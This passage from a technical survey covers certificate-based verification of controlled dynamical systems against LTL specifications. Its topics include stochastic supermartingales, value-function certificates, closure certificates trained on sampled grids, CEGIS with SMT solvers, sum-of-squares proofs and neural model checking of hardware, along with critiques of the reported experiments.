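The noise in some of these tests is also mild. In one model, the temperature has to settle between 292 and 298 kelvin, and noise raises or lowers it by 0.1 kelvin at each step. With the controller the solver found, each step shrinks the distance to the equilibrium of about 294.5 kelvin by roughly 4%, so the noise cannot sustain a deviation of more than about 2.4 kelvin. Every trajectory therefore satisfies the specification, and one could prove this without probabilities.

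### Lower bounds on the probability

Henzinger and colleagues address quantitative satisfaction with a limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingale, which they define on the product with an LDBA. It has three components:

- **An invariant I**, which contains every reachable product state.
- **A safety function S.** It is at most some η ≤ 0 at the initial states and at least 0 at reachable rejecting states, from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state. Wherever S ≤ 0, its expected value falls by at least ε > 0 per step, and the change in a single step always lies within a fixed interval of length M.
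- **A liveness function V**, which is nonnegative on I. Wherever S ≤ 0, its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at non-accepting states and rises by at most a fixed amount at accepting ones.

The conditions on expected changes need to hold for only one automaton move, but it must be the same move for S and V. Otherwise, one resolver might keep the run safe and another might make it accept, even though no single resolver does both.

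The safety function limits the probability that the process ever leaves the region where S < 0. It starts at depth |η| and drifts downwards on average, so to leave the region, random fluctuations have to overcome both the depth and the drift. A concentration inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−8|η|ε/M²). The liveness function proves that, with probability 1, the run either leaves the region or visits accepting states infinitely often. Subtracting the probability of leaving gives

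p = 1 − exp(−8|η|ε/M²).

The running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. If the walk passes 100, it freezes there. The specification GF (x ≤ 0) fails if the walk freezes, so it holds with probability less than 1.

Henzinger and colleagues take S = −9 + (5/16)x in both automaton states. At the start x is at most 3, so S is below η = −8. The walk moves by −0.5 per step on average, so S falls by an average of 5/32. Its changes span an interval of length 15/16, so M = 1 is enough. The exponent is 8 × 8 × 5/32 = 10, so p = 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

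The actual probability of failure is far smaller than the certificate's bound. The expected value of e^(1.5x) falls at every step of this walk, so the probability of ever passing 100 from x ≤ 3 is at most e^(4.5)/e^(150), or about 10⁻⁶³. The certificate's bound is looser partly because S reaches 0 at x = 28.8, long before the walk can freeze.

The requirement that S keep falling also excludes many closed loops. A successful run stays in the region forever, so S must fall forever on average, which a polynomial on a bounded state space cannot do because it has a minimum. For the noisy charger on [0, 1], no polynomial S can prove any positive p, although GF a holds with probability 1. The random walk avoids the problem because it drifts towards minus infinity. For the charger, we can add a step counter n to the state and take S = −1 − n, with the Streett supermartingale above as V. S then changes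 by exactly −1 at every step, so we can make M arbitrarily small and p arbitrarily close to 1.

The search algorithm assumes piecewise polynomial dynamics, a polynomial controller, atomic propositions defined by polynomial conditions, and known moments of the noise, such as its mean and variance. It proceeds like Chatterjee and colleagues' search for polynomial ranking functions and also returns "unknown" if the solver finds no solution.

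Henzinger and colleagues tested linear templates on the random walk and on a version with a control input, where the disturbance pushes the state upwards and the controller has to counteract it. They report a probability of 0.9999 for every specification:

| Task | Specifications | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the uncontrolled walk | 6 | 0.35 to 172.28 |
| Finding a controller and a certificate | 5 | 0.39 to 46.68 |

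The verification tasks involved no controller and the control tasks used linear controllers, so these experiments did not test a neural network either. Both systems have one state variable and a tiny probability of failure. The experiments show that the search can work, but they don't test how it behaves when the required probability p is close to the true one.

### When a stochastic certificate is certain to exist

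A property can hold almost surely without having a Streett supermartingale. Kura and Unno proved that one exists exactly when the expected number of visits to A before the process reaches B is finite, and this expectation can be infinite even when the number of visits is finite with probability 1.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets $1 on a fair coin. Once in debt, the gambler can keep playing, but with a coin that wins less than half the time. The question is whether the gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

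Suppose that the second coin wins with probability 0.4. From a debt of $1, the probability of ever becoming solvent again is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. From solvency, the fair coin leads back to debt with probability 1. The chance of at least n returns to solvency is then (2/3)ⁿ, so with probability 1 the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. But a fair random walk takes infinitely long on average to reach debt, so the expected number of solvent steps is infinite. If A is the set of solvent states and B is empty, no Streett supermartingale exists.

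The completeness paper replaces the single decreasing quantity with a proof about regions. For each Streett pair (A, B), it uses a region J outside A. All these regions lie inside one common region I, and two conditions have to hold:

1. From every state in J, the probability of returning to A is at most some fixed r < 1.
2. From every state in I, the process reaches B, J or the outside of I with probability 1.

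The Streett condition then holds with at least the probability that the process stays in I forever. A run that stays in I violates the condition only if it visits A infinitely often and B only finitely often. After its last visit to B, such a run keeps returning to J by condition 2, and each time it goes from J back to A with probability at most r. The probability of n such returns to A is at most rⁿ, so the violating runs have total probability 0. For the casino, I contains every state, J is the set of debts, and r is 2/3.

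Suitable regions always exist if the property holds almost surely. I can be the set of states from which the property has probability 1, and J can be the set of states in I but outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most 1/2.

If the property holds with probability between 0 and 1, the set I can consist of the states from which it holds with probability at least 1/k. Along almost every trajectory, the probability that the property holds, given the trajectory so far, tends to 1 if the property holds and to 0 if it fails. As k grows, the probability of staying in I therefore approaches the true probability. The method can prove a lower bound within any chosen ε > 0 of the true probability, which the paper calls ε-completeness.

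This decomposition covers Markov chains on general state spaces, including continuous ones, whose transition probabilities do not change over time. Turning it into supermartingale certificates requires a complete proof rule for reaching a region with probability 1. The paper takes such rules from earlier work on countably infinite state spaces, so its completeness theorem for certificates is also limited to those spaces. The theorem covers the noisy charger with one fixed starting point, because w has only two values and the loop can reach only countably many positions. It generally does not cover loops with uniform or Gaussian noise.

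The regions in the completeness proof depend on the probabilities being bounded and may not have a simple shape. The paper's two stated contributions, the decomposition and the certificates derived from it, are theoretical and do not involve a neural-network controller.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by rewarding it for reaching desirable states. Many of its algorithms also estimate the policy's value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ < 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) shows how to choose rewards so that the value function yields a Streett supermartingale.

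For recurrence, the reward is 1 in the target region and 0 elsewhere. The value rises as the target gets closer, so subtracting it from its largest possible amount, 1/(1 − γ), gives a nonnegative quantity that falls. In the noiseless charger loop with γ = 0.9, the value is 10 once x < 0.1, because the loop collects a reward at every later step. A state k steps earlier has value 10 × 0.9ᵏ. Writing W for 10 minus the value, we get:

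| x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the target | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| W | 3.439 | 2.71 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |

W decreases by at least 0.729 at each step outside the target. With noise, a fixed minimum decrease requires a common upper bound on the expected time to the target, because discounting makes the differences in W between states far from the target very small.

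For a general pair (A, B), the first reward design also gives a reward of 1 in states from which the process will almost surely never visit A or B again. The theorem assumes that the process reaches B or one of these states with probability 1, and that the expected time to do so has a common bound for all starting states in A. Abate, Contro and colleagues say the first assumption is equivalent to almost-sure satisfaction. This is true for finite systems but not for infinite ones. In the lending casino, a gambler in debt always has some chance of becoming solvent again, so no state receives the reward, even though the property holds almost surely.

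Their second design does not require knowledge of such states. It gives a reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and applies the discount only in those two regions. If the expected number of visits to A before B has a common bound, and the reward is large enough compared with the penalty, the value function again gives a certificate. The discount is unusual for reinforcement learning, and Abate, Contro and colleagues leave open how well learning algorithms would work with it.

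They tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with walls and slippery floors. A move succeeds with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight LTL specifications, they compared a policy that satisfies it almost surely with one that does not. The Streett automata had two to seven states, so the products had at most 2,800 states. They computed each value function exactly by solving a linear system, then checked the certificate's conditions at every reachable state.

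All eight satisfying policies passed the check, and the other eight failed. The probabilistic model checker PRISM computed a satisfaction probability of 1 for the first group on every specification, and probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83 for the second. The results agree with the theorems, but PRISM can already solve problems of this size without certificates. The policies were not neural networks, and the value functions were not learned from data.

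Abate, Contro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was not yet a data-driven method for finding supermartingale certificates for omega-regular properties. The closest work on neural controllers is by Wang and colleagues, who use closure certificates for almost-sure satisfaction.

In a continuous state space, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and approximation errors could break the inequalities. But the theorem's assumptions would not need checking, because any approximate function that satisfies the supermartingale conditions throughout an invariant is a valid certificate, regardless of how the network was trained. These conditions are difficult to check because they involve an expected value at infinitely many states. One approach is to bound how much the functions can change between sampled points.

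## Training a certificate from sampled states

Nadali and colleagues use this approach to find closure certificates for noise-free loops whose equations are unknown. They assume that a simulator returns f(x) for any chosen x, and that f is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how much f(x) can change when x changes slightly.

The certificate network T takes two product states as input, each consisting of a loop state and the number of an automaton state. In all their experiments, T has one hidden layer of 80 ReLU neurons. For a loop with two state variables, T has six inputs and 641 weights and biases.

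### From three conditions to one loss

A closure certificate must satisfy three conditions, two of which are implications. Nadali and colleagues replace each condition with a single inequality g ≥ 0. Below, s′ is a successor of s, t is any product state, s₀ is an initial state, and y and y′ are accepting states. We write κ for the fixed decrease between visits to accepting states, because η now stands for a safety margin.

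- g₁ = T(s, s′)
- g₂ = T(s, t) − T(s′, t)
- g₃ = (1 − λ₁)T(s₀, y) − T(s₀, y′) − κ − λ₂T(y, y′)

If g₂ ≥ 0, then T(s, t) is at least T(s′, t), so it is nonnegative whenever T(s′, t) is. In g₃, λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. When T(s₀, y) and T(y, y′) are both nonnegative, g₃ ≥ 0 implies that T(s₀, y′) is at most T(s₀, y) − κ, as the original condition requires. When either value is negative, its term raises g₃ and makes the inequality easier to satisfy. The new inequalities are stricter than the implications, so some valid certificates fail them. Nadali and colleagues accept this because training on the implications was much less stable.

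The loss adds up the shortfalls from a margin η > 0:

loss = ReLU(η − g₁) + ReLU(η − g₂) + ReLU(η − g₃).

If η = 0.05 and g₂ = 0.03 at some sample, for example, that sample adds 0.02 to the loss. The loss is zero exactly when all three quantities are at least η. The full algorithm is:

1. Divide the state space into cells of width at most ε, with a single label in each cell, and take the centre of each cell as a sample.
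2. Query the simulator for f at every sample.
3. Train T by gradient descent until the loss is zero for all combinations of samples and automaton states.
4. Estimate a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast g₁, g₂ and g₃ can change, and check that Lε/2 ≤ η.
5. If training or the check fails, change the network, the learning rate or the grid and start again. After too many failures, return "inconclusive".

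### From the samples to every state

A function g has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r changes its value by at most Lr. Nadali and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so every state is within ε/2 of the centre of its cell. The same holds for pairs and triples of states, because no coordinate differs by more than ε/2.

Let z be any combination of states that appears in one of the inequalities, and let z_d be the combination of the matching cell centres. The labels agree, so the automaton has the same moves at both. Zero loss gives g(z_d) ≥ η, and therefore

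g(z) ≥ g(z_d) − Lε/2 ≥ η − Lε/2 ≥ 0.

All three inequalities therefore hold everywhere, so T is a closure certificate and the loop satisfies its specification. For this to hold, the grid lines must also follow the boundary of the initial set, because g₃ applies only to initial states s₀.

Multiplying T, κ and η by 10 also multiplies L by 10 and leaves the check unchanged, so only the ratio of L to η matters. L also depends on the controller, because g₁ and g₂ contain f. If T has Lipschitz constant L_T and f has Lipschitz constant L_f ≥ 1, then g₂ has Lipschitz constant at most L_T(1 + L_f). A controller that reacts sharply to small changes in the state therefore requires a finer grid.

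### Three case studies

Nadali and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional Kuramoto oscillator, the temperatures of two connected rooms, and an inverted pendulum. Only the pendulum has a neural-network controller, which they trained for safety. Each system has three labels, a, b and c, where c marks the unsafe region.

| System | ε | η | Estimated L | Lε/2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
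| Kuramoto oscillator | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2798 | 0.0028 | 5 hours |
| Two rooms | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6814 | 0.17 | about 4 hours |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.002 | 0.025 | not reported |

In every row, Lε/2 is below η, so Nadali and colleagues conclude that all three systems satisfy the specification.

According to the paper's text, the specification is that the system never visits c and visits a only finitely often, but this makes sense only with b in place of a, because b is the region that these systems can leave for good. Label a covers every state outside b and c, and b is only a small region in each system. The oscillator settles at about 1.78 radians and the rooms at about 16.1 degrees, both in a. The pendulum cannot stay in b, where its angle lies between 0.1 and 0.15 and its velocity is at least 0.1. With time steps of 0.01, the angle grows by at least 0.001 per step, so the pendulum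 leaves b within about 50 steps. A pendulum that avoids c must therefore visit a infinitely often, whatever its controller does.

Another problem with the two-room study is that its unsafe region, as printed, lies outside its state space. The state space covers temperatures from 9 to 19 degrees, while the unsafe region runs from 21 to 23 degrees in both rooms. The safety half of the specification is therefore trivially true.

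The pendulum's grid shows how the work grows. Each of the two state variables ranges over an interval of length π/2, which takes 32 cells of width 0.05, so the grid has 1,024 cells. The simulator runs only once per cell, but g₂ involves pairs of states, and there are about a million pairs of cells. The initial set covers about 81 cells, so g₃ involves about 85 million triples. Each pair or triple also counts once for every relevant combination of automaton states.

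Four state variables at the same resolution would give about a million cells, a trillion pairs and 7 × 10¹⁵ triples. A certificate over single states would need only the million cells.

### Why the margin fails for closure certificates

The proof is sound only if the value used for L is not too low. Nadali and colleagues estimate L after training. Existing methods can compute a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the certificate network. If the Lipschitz constant of f is unknown, Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating it with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the steepest slopes at sampled points, but this estimate can be too low.

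In these case studies, the reported values of L are too low to be consistent with zero loss. The halving loop x' = 0.5x from the earlier sections shows why. It has a fixed point at x = 0, where the product with the automaton for FG ¬a can move from (0, q0) back to itself. On this transition s′ = s, so g₂ = T(s, t) − T(s, t) = 0 for every T. But zero loss requires g₂ ≥ η at the centre of the cell that contains 0. Since g₂ has to rise from 0 to η within a distance of ε/2, L must be at least 2η/ε.

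The problem arises even without a fixed point. Take any infinite product run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and let t be a sampled state. Zero loss on the samples implies that g₂ ≥ η − Lε/2 along the whole run, so T(sᵢ, t) falls by at least that much at every step. If η − Lε/2 were positive, T would eventually fall below any bound. But T is a ReLU network on a compact state space, so it is bounded, and η − Lε/2 cannot be positive.

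Zero loss therefore implies Lε/2 ≥ η, while the final check requires Lε/2 ≤ η. The theorem is correct, but its two premises can both hold only if Lε/2 = η. For the three case studies, zero loss would require L to be at least 1.0, 0.8 and 8, but the reported values are 0.28, 0.68 and 1.002. The bound for the pendulum assumes that at least one trajectory stays in the state space forever, which the safety property requires.

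Either the estimates of L are too low or the loss was not zero at every combination of samples. In both cases, the experiments do not prove the specifications, though they may still be true. For the oscillator, a direct calculation shows that every trajectory from the initial set stays between 1.39 and 2.06 radians, below the unsafe region, which begins at 2.44.

The difficulty comes from adding a margin to a condition that only requires a value not to increase. The co-Büchi ranking functions of the negation route have the same problem at non-accepting states, where B may have to stay constant forever. A Büchi ranking function on the direct route avoids this problem because B has to fall only until the next visit to an accepting state and can then rise again.

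For the halving loop and the specification GF a, where a means x < 0.1, let B(x, p0) = x + 0.08 and B(x, p1) = 0.03. B must fall by at least 0.02 per step in the non-accepting state p0. With 20 cells of width 0.05, B is at least 0.03 at the cell centres, and so is the amount by which each fall exceeds 0.02. None of these quantities changes faster than x, so L = 1 and Lε/2 = 0.025, which is less than 0.03. Twenty samples are therefore enough to prove GF a.

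Barrier certificates can also gain a margin if we accept a weaker conclusion. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* allows B to rise by up to c at each step. If B is at most 0 at the initial states and at least 10 at the unsafe states, then c = 0.01 proves safety for 999 steps. Only c = 0 proves safety for an infinite run, and then the margin causes the same conflict as before.

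### Tighter Lipschitz bounds

Even where a margin is possible, a loose bound on L can make the grid too large to check. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for noisy loops with neural controllers. Its specifications are reach-avoid tasks, in which the system must, with probability at least ρ, reach a target before any unsafe state.

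The standard certificate for such a task is a positive function V that is at most 1 at initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at unsafe states. Outside the target, the expected value of V must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step while V is below 1/(1 − ρ). The system can reach an unsafe state only if V grows from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ) despite falling on average, which happens with probability at most 1 − ρ.

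A high ρ makes V very steep. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and unsafe states. If these states are 0.5 apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least two million. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm W = ln V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant is about 28.

In terms of W, the expected decrease condition requires ln E[exp(W(x′))] to be lower than W(x) by a fixed amount, where x′ is the random next state and E is the average over the noise. If W changes by at most r within a cell, V changes by a factor of at most eʳ, so the check can allow for the change by subtracting r, however large V is. In an example with ρ = 0.9999, the logarithmic check works with cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension.

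Their second improvement is a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network. The usual bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, one for each layer. Consider the small network

y = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂),

with distance measured by adding up the changes in x₁ and x₂. Changing x₁ by 1 changes the inputs of the two neurons by 4 and 1, a total of 5, and the output layer multiplies a change by at most 2. The usual bound is therefore 5 × 2 = 10. But this applies the factor 2 to both neurons, although the first neuron has output weight 1. Giving each neuron its own weight lowers the bound to 6.

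Writing ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 reduces the bound further, because the z/2 terms are linear and can cancel across neurons, which a product of norms does not account for. Combining both ideas gives a bound of 4, which is exact because y = 4x₁ − x₂ wherever only the first neuron is active.

Badings and colleagues use these bounds while alternating between training and checking. If a condition fails only because a cell is too wide, the checker splits that cell. If it fails at the sampled point itself, splitting the cell would not help, so the checker returns the point as a counterexample for further training. Training also adjusts the controller, so the final proof applies to the adjusted controller and may not apply to the original.

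They tested probabilities from 0.8 to 0.999999 with a limit of 30 minutes per run, and counted a task as solved if at least eight of ten runs succeeded. On the tasks with two state variables, the highest probabilities they verified were:

| Task | Without either improvement | With both | Average time with both (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 42 |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 0.999999 | 175 |
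| Pendulum | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 137 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 137 |

More state variables made the problem harder. With three variables, the method reached 0.999999 on one task in about 7.5 minutes, but only 0.9999 on another. In preliminary tests with four, it reached 0.9999 within 90 minutes in five of ten runs.

Reach-avoid tasks end once the system reaches its target, so these experiments do not cover recurrence or persistence. The tighter Lipschitz bounds would apply to any neural certificate, including a Büchi ranking function. The logarithm helps mainly when a certificate must take very large values, as it does here for high probabilities.

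### Random samples instead of a grid

The scenario approach avoids the grid by drawing samples at random. It applies to convex problems, such as finding the coefficients of a polynomial certificate when the multipliers in its inequalities are fixed. One solves the problem for N independent samples and obtains a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With confidence 1 − β, the solution violates its conditions with probability at most α at a new random sample. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* gives a sufficient number of samples for v coefficients:

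N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + v + 1).

The quadratic closure certificate for six state variables and two automaton states has 364 coefficients. With α = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, about 77,600 samples are enough. A grid with only ten cells per axis would have a million cells and a trillion pairs.

However, the guarantee allows a fraction α of the samples to violate the conditions, and an infinite run can stay in violating states forever. In the halving loop on [0, 1], the interval [0, 0.01] makes up 1% of the state space, but every trajectory enters it within seven steps and never leaves. A certificate that may fail on this interval proves nothing about what happens infinitely often. Raising the confidence does not help, because β concerns only the chance of drawing unrepresentative samples.

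In *Data-Driven Verification of Dynamical Systems via Closure Certificates*, Iraji, Galarza-Jimenez and Zamani (2025) obtain either a PAC guarantee from random samples or a deterministic one from a grid and a Lipschitz bound. The PAC version needs fewer samples than Nadali and colleagues' method, but its guarantee is weaker. In *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) also use a scenario program, as an alternative to sum-of-squares programming. They search for a set of functions that covers one-step transitions first, then two-step transitions, and so on until the functions together describe a transition invariant.

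Other data-driven methods address simpler specifications. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains neural certificates on past trajectories to verify reachability, safety and reach-while-avoid properties. *Data-Driven Controller Synthesis via Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates With Formal Guarantees* uses a grid and a Lipschitz bound to design controllers under which the system enters a given region at most a fixed number of times.

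Combining a PAC guarantee with an invariant can extend it to infinite runs. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) does this for safety, using a set that the system cannot leave under any disturbance. Once inside, the system stays safe forever, so the statistical argument is needed only for the finite time before it enters. In the halving loop, the region x < 0.1 is such a set, and reaching it once is enough to prove both GF a and FG a.

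Known structure in the dynamics can also replace some samples. A monotone system preserves order, meaning that if x ≤ y then f(x) ≤ f(y). The images of a cell's lowest and highest corners therefore bound the image of the whole cell, so no Lipschitz constant is needed. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes a method by Alavi and colleagues that uses this property to verify safety with far less data than Lipschitz-based methods need. The halving loop is monotone, but a trained controller may not preserve order, even when the plant does.

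## Checking certificates with exact solvers

Checking a certificate on a grid of samples requires its condition to hold with a margin, which co-Büchi ranking functions often lack. An exact solver needs no margin because it treats the condition as a formula about all states at once, and either finds a state that violates it or proves that there is none.

The search for a certificate can then use any method, including gradient descent, which guarantees nothing by itself. Abate calls the outcome a neural proof, in which a network is trained on samples and a solver then uses the full model to check that the certificate's conditions hold at every state. This check requires the plant's equations and the controller's weights, whereas the methods of the previous section required only a simulator.

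### The learn-and-check loop

The usual procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. It alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner chooses a certificate whose conditions hold at every state in a finite data set.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the violating state joins the data set and the learner tries again. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

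Finding a certificate for the halving loop x' = 0.5x on [0, 1] takes only two rounds. Take the product with the automaton for FG ¬a, where a means x < 0.1, and use the template B(x, q0) = 1, B(x, q1) = kx, with η = 0.05 and k unknown. For x ≥ 0.1, a move into the accepting state q1 requires kx/2 ≤ 1, and a move within q1 requires kx/2 ≥ 0.05. With the single sample x = 1, the learner may return k = 0.1. The verifier then returns the counterexample x = 0.1, where B falls by only 0.005. Adding this state to the data set forces k to be at least 1. With k = 1, the verifier finds no violation, and B is the certificate we found by hand earlier.

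The loop can also run forever. Suppose the verifier always returned the midpoint between 0.1 and the smallest sample so far, and the learner always chose the smallest k that fitted the data. Then k would approach 1 without ever reaching it. A learner that chose the largest permitted value, k = 2, would succeed in the first round.

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) presents Fossil 2.0, a tool of this kind. Its solver returns one counterexample at a time, and a single state gives the learner little information, so the tool adds random points near that state and follows the gradient to points where the violation is worse. It also rounds the network's coefficients before the check, so the proof applies to the rounded function.

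### What the solver has to encode

For a closed loop x' = g(x, π(x)) with controller network π, the co-Büchi conditions lead to one query for each automaton move from q to q′. A state x is a counterexample if all of these hold:

- the label of x permits the move;
- B(x, q) ≥ 0;
- x′ = g(x, π(x));
- B(x′, q′) is negative, or it exceeds B(x, q), or q is accepting and B(x′, q′) exceeds B(x, q) − η.

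A separate query covers the initial states. If B is also a network, the formula contains the controller once and the certificate twice, at x and x′. The decrease condition of a closure certificate contains three copies of the certificate network but no controller.

Each ReLU neuron with input z and output y adds a choice between two cases, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. A controller with one neuron and a certificate with 13 give 1 + 13 + 13 = 27 choices, and therefore about 134 million combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the worst-case number of combinations to check still doubles with each added choice.

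The tools differ in the functions they accept and in how far one can trust the answer:

| Tool | Functions it accepts | Meaning of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, an SMT solver | polynomials, with case distinctions such as ReLU | exact both ways |
| dReal, an SMT solver | also tanh, sine, exponentials and the like | proofs are exact, counterexamples may be false |
| Bitwuzla, an SMT solver for bit-vectors | integer arithmetic of fixed width | exact both ways |
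| Network verifiers such as Marabou | piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU | depends on the method; bounding methods may be inconclusive |
| SOS programming | polynomials, on regions given by polynomial inequalities | a proof up to numerical error; failure is inconclusive |

The false counterexamples come from dReal's tolerance δ. As Edwards and colleagues explain, the solver never misses a real violation, but it may report a state that violates the condition only after a perturbation of size δ. For a co-Büchi ranking function, this brings back the margin problem. Along a run that stays in non-accepting states forever, B never rises or becomes negative, so its decreases must shrink towards zero. Eventually B decreases by less than δ, and dReal may report the state where this happens even though B is valid. Exact arithmetic avoids this, but it limits the controller and the plant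 to functions that Z3 or a bit-vector solver can handle.

Dedicated verifiers exploit the layered structure of a neural network. If the plant is linear, the controller, plant and certificate combine into one larger ReLU network. A plant with sines or products can't be written exactly as a ReLU network, so one has to enclose its dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds and prove the certificate's condition for every value between the bounds.

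Edwards and colleagues suggest Marabou or interval bound propagation because SMT solvers scale poorly on nonlinear arithmetic. Interval bound propagation passes a box of states through the layers and keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value. It is fast, but it does not track how the values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.2 in the halving loop, x′ lies between 0.05 and 0.1, and the two intervals alone show only that x − x′ ≥ 0, although the true decrease is at least 0.05. Smaller boxes tighten the bound, but a box of width w that starts at 0.1 gives 0.05 − w/2, which is below 0.05 for any positive width. If η were 0.04 instead, boxes of width 0.02 would be small enough.

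### A ranking condition as a sum of squares

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals p₁² + … + pₘ² for some polynomials pᵢ. Such a polynomial is never negative, and a convex optimiser can search for the squares.

We can put the decrease condition of the halving loop in this form. The polynomial g(x) = (x − 0.1)(1 − x) is nonnegative exactly when x lies between 0.1 and 1, where moves within q1 are possible. Writing B(x) for B(x, q1), the condition is that B(x) − B(x/2) − η ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) ≥ 0. It follows if

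B(x) − B(x/2) − η − τ(x)B(x) − λ(x)g(x)

is a sum of squares, where the multipliers τ and λ are themselves sums of squares. Wherever B and g are nonnegative, the two subtracted products are nonnegative as well, so the first three terms must add up to at least zero.

For B(x) = x and η = 0.05, the choice τ = 0 and λ = 5/9 works. The expression becomes x/2 − 0.05 − (5/9)(x − 0.1)(1 − x), which equals (5/9)(x − 0.1)², as multiplying out confirms.

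The search must find the coefficients of B, τ and λ together. The product λg is linear in the coefficients of λ because g is known, but τB multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. The usual solution is to fix τ in advance, though this can exclude valid certificates. For example, with the template B(x) = kx and τ = 0.5, the decrease of 0.5kx cancels against τB = 0.5kx, so no value of k works.

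Murali and colleagues face the same product in *Control Closure Certificates*. Their condition for finitely many visits uses a closure certificate T to say which states may be reachable, and a ranking function Z that has to fall between visits. For visits w and w′ on a run from x₀, the polynomial that must be a sum of squares is

Z(w) − Z(w′) − τ₄T(x₀, w) − τ₅T(w, w′) − ξ − λg,

where ξ is the required fall and g now describes the region of the three states. Both T and Z are unknown, and the researchers set τ₄ and τ₅ to 1.

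The optimiser also works in floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can invalidate its proofs. In the example above, rounding λ from 5/9 to 0.56 makes the expression negative between 0.1 and about 0.107, so it is no longer a sum of squares and no longer proves the certificate, even though the certificate is still valid. Edwards and colleagues call such numerical methods generally unsound for this reason, and a careful user would check the resulting polynomial with an exact solver.

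### Neural model checking of hardware

The largest experiments with learned certificates for LTL are on digital circuits. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues verify hardware designs written in SystemVerilog. They use a neural network as the certificate, while the circuits themselves have finitely many states and contain no neural controller.

The method takes the negation route and trains a co-Büchi ranking function. Each state of the NBA for ¬φ gets its own small network, which maps the circuit's register values to a rank. For a sampled move from (r, q) to (r′, q′), the loss is

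ReLU(V(r′, q′) − V(r, q) + ε),

with the margin ε present only if q is accepting. The samples come from random simulations that start in arbitrary states of the circuit and the automaton.

Once the loss is zero on all samples, the tool converts the weights to integers and gives Bitwuzla a formula for a single violating step. In integer arithmetic, a rank that falls must fall by at least 1, and "does not rise" is an exact comparison, so none of the margin problems arise. The rank also has a lowest value because the circuit has finitely many states.

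One example is a buffer that fills up to 7 packets, empties, and starts again. The specification requires it to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The NBA for the negation nondeterministically chooses when to move from its initial state to an accepting state for either "never full again" or "never empty again". In the accepting state for "never full again", the rank counts down the steps until the buffer is next full, when the automaton has no transition available. In the initial state, the rank is always 14, the length of a full cycle.

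Giacobbe and colleagues compared their prototype with two academic model checkers, ABC and nuXmv, and two unnamed commercial tools on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours each:

| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Commercial tool X | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |
| Commercial tool Y | 0 |

The networks had two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 neurons. Training reached zero loss on 93% of the tasks, usually within five minutes, and only four tasks needed a counterexample from the solver to correct the network. Checking took up most of the time and was slower than training on 97% of the tasks. On all ten designs of a video controller, training got stuck in local minima and the prototype completed none of the tasks. On a serial transmitter, the neural method took minutes, while every other tool in the table except tool Y needed less than a second.

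### One network for the invariant and the ranking

The 2024 method requires the ranking conditions to hold at every state, including those the circuit never reaches. A single unreachable accepting cycle therefore makes it fail, just as ranking functions without an invariant failed on the robot stuck at x = 3. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction.

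The certificate is a function V with a threshold κ. Initial states must have V ≤ κ, and the ranking conditions apply only where V ≤ κ. Since V never rises along a run there, the set where V ≤ κ is an inductive invariant without any further condition.

The same idea works for continuous closed loops if V has a lower bound, as every continuous function on a compact state space does. It handles the modified charger loop, which halves x for x up to 1 but leaves a robot at x = 3 stuck. No continuous co-Büchi ranking function exists for that loop, because the definition uses B ≥ 0 both to mark the reachable states and to stop the descent. With an upper threshold, V(x, q) = x and κ = 1 are enough. V falls by at least 0.05 at every accepting visit below the threshold, and the conditions don't apply to the stuck state, where V = 3.

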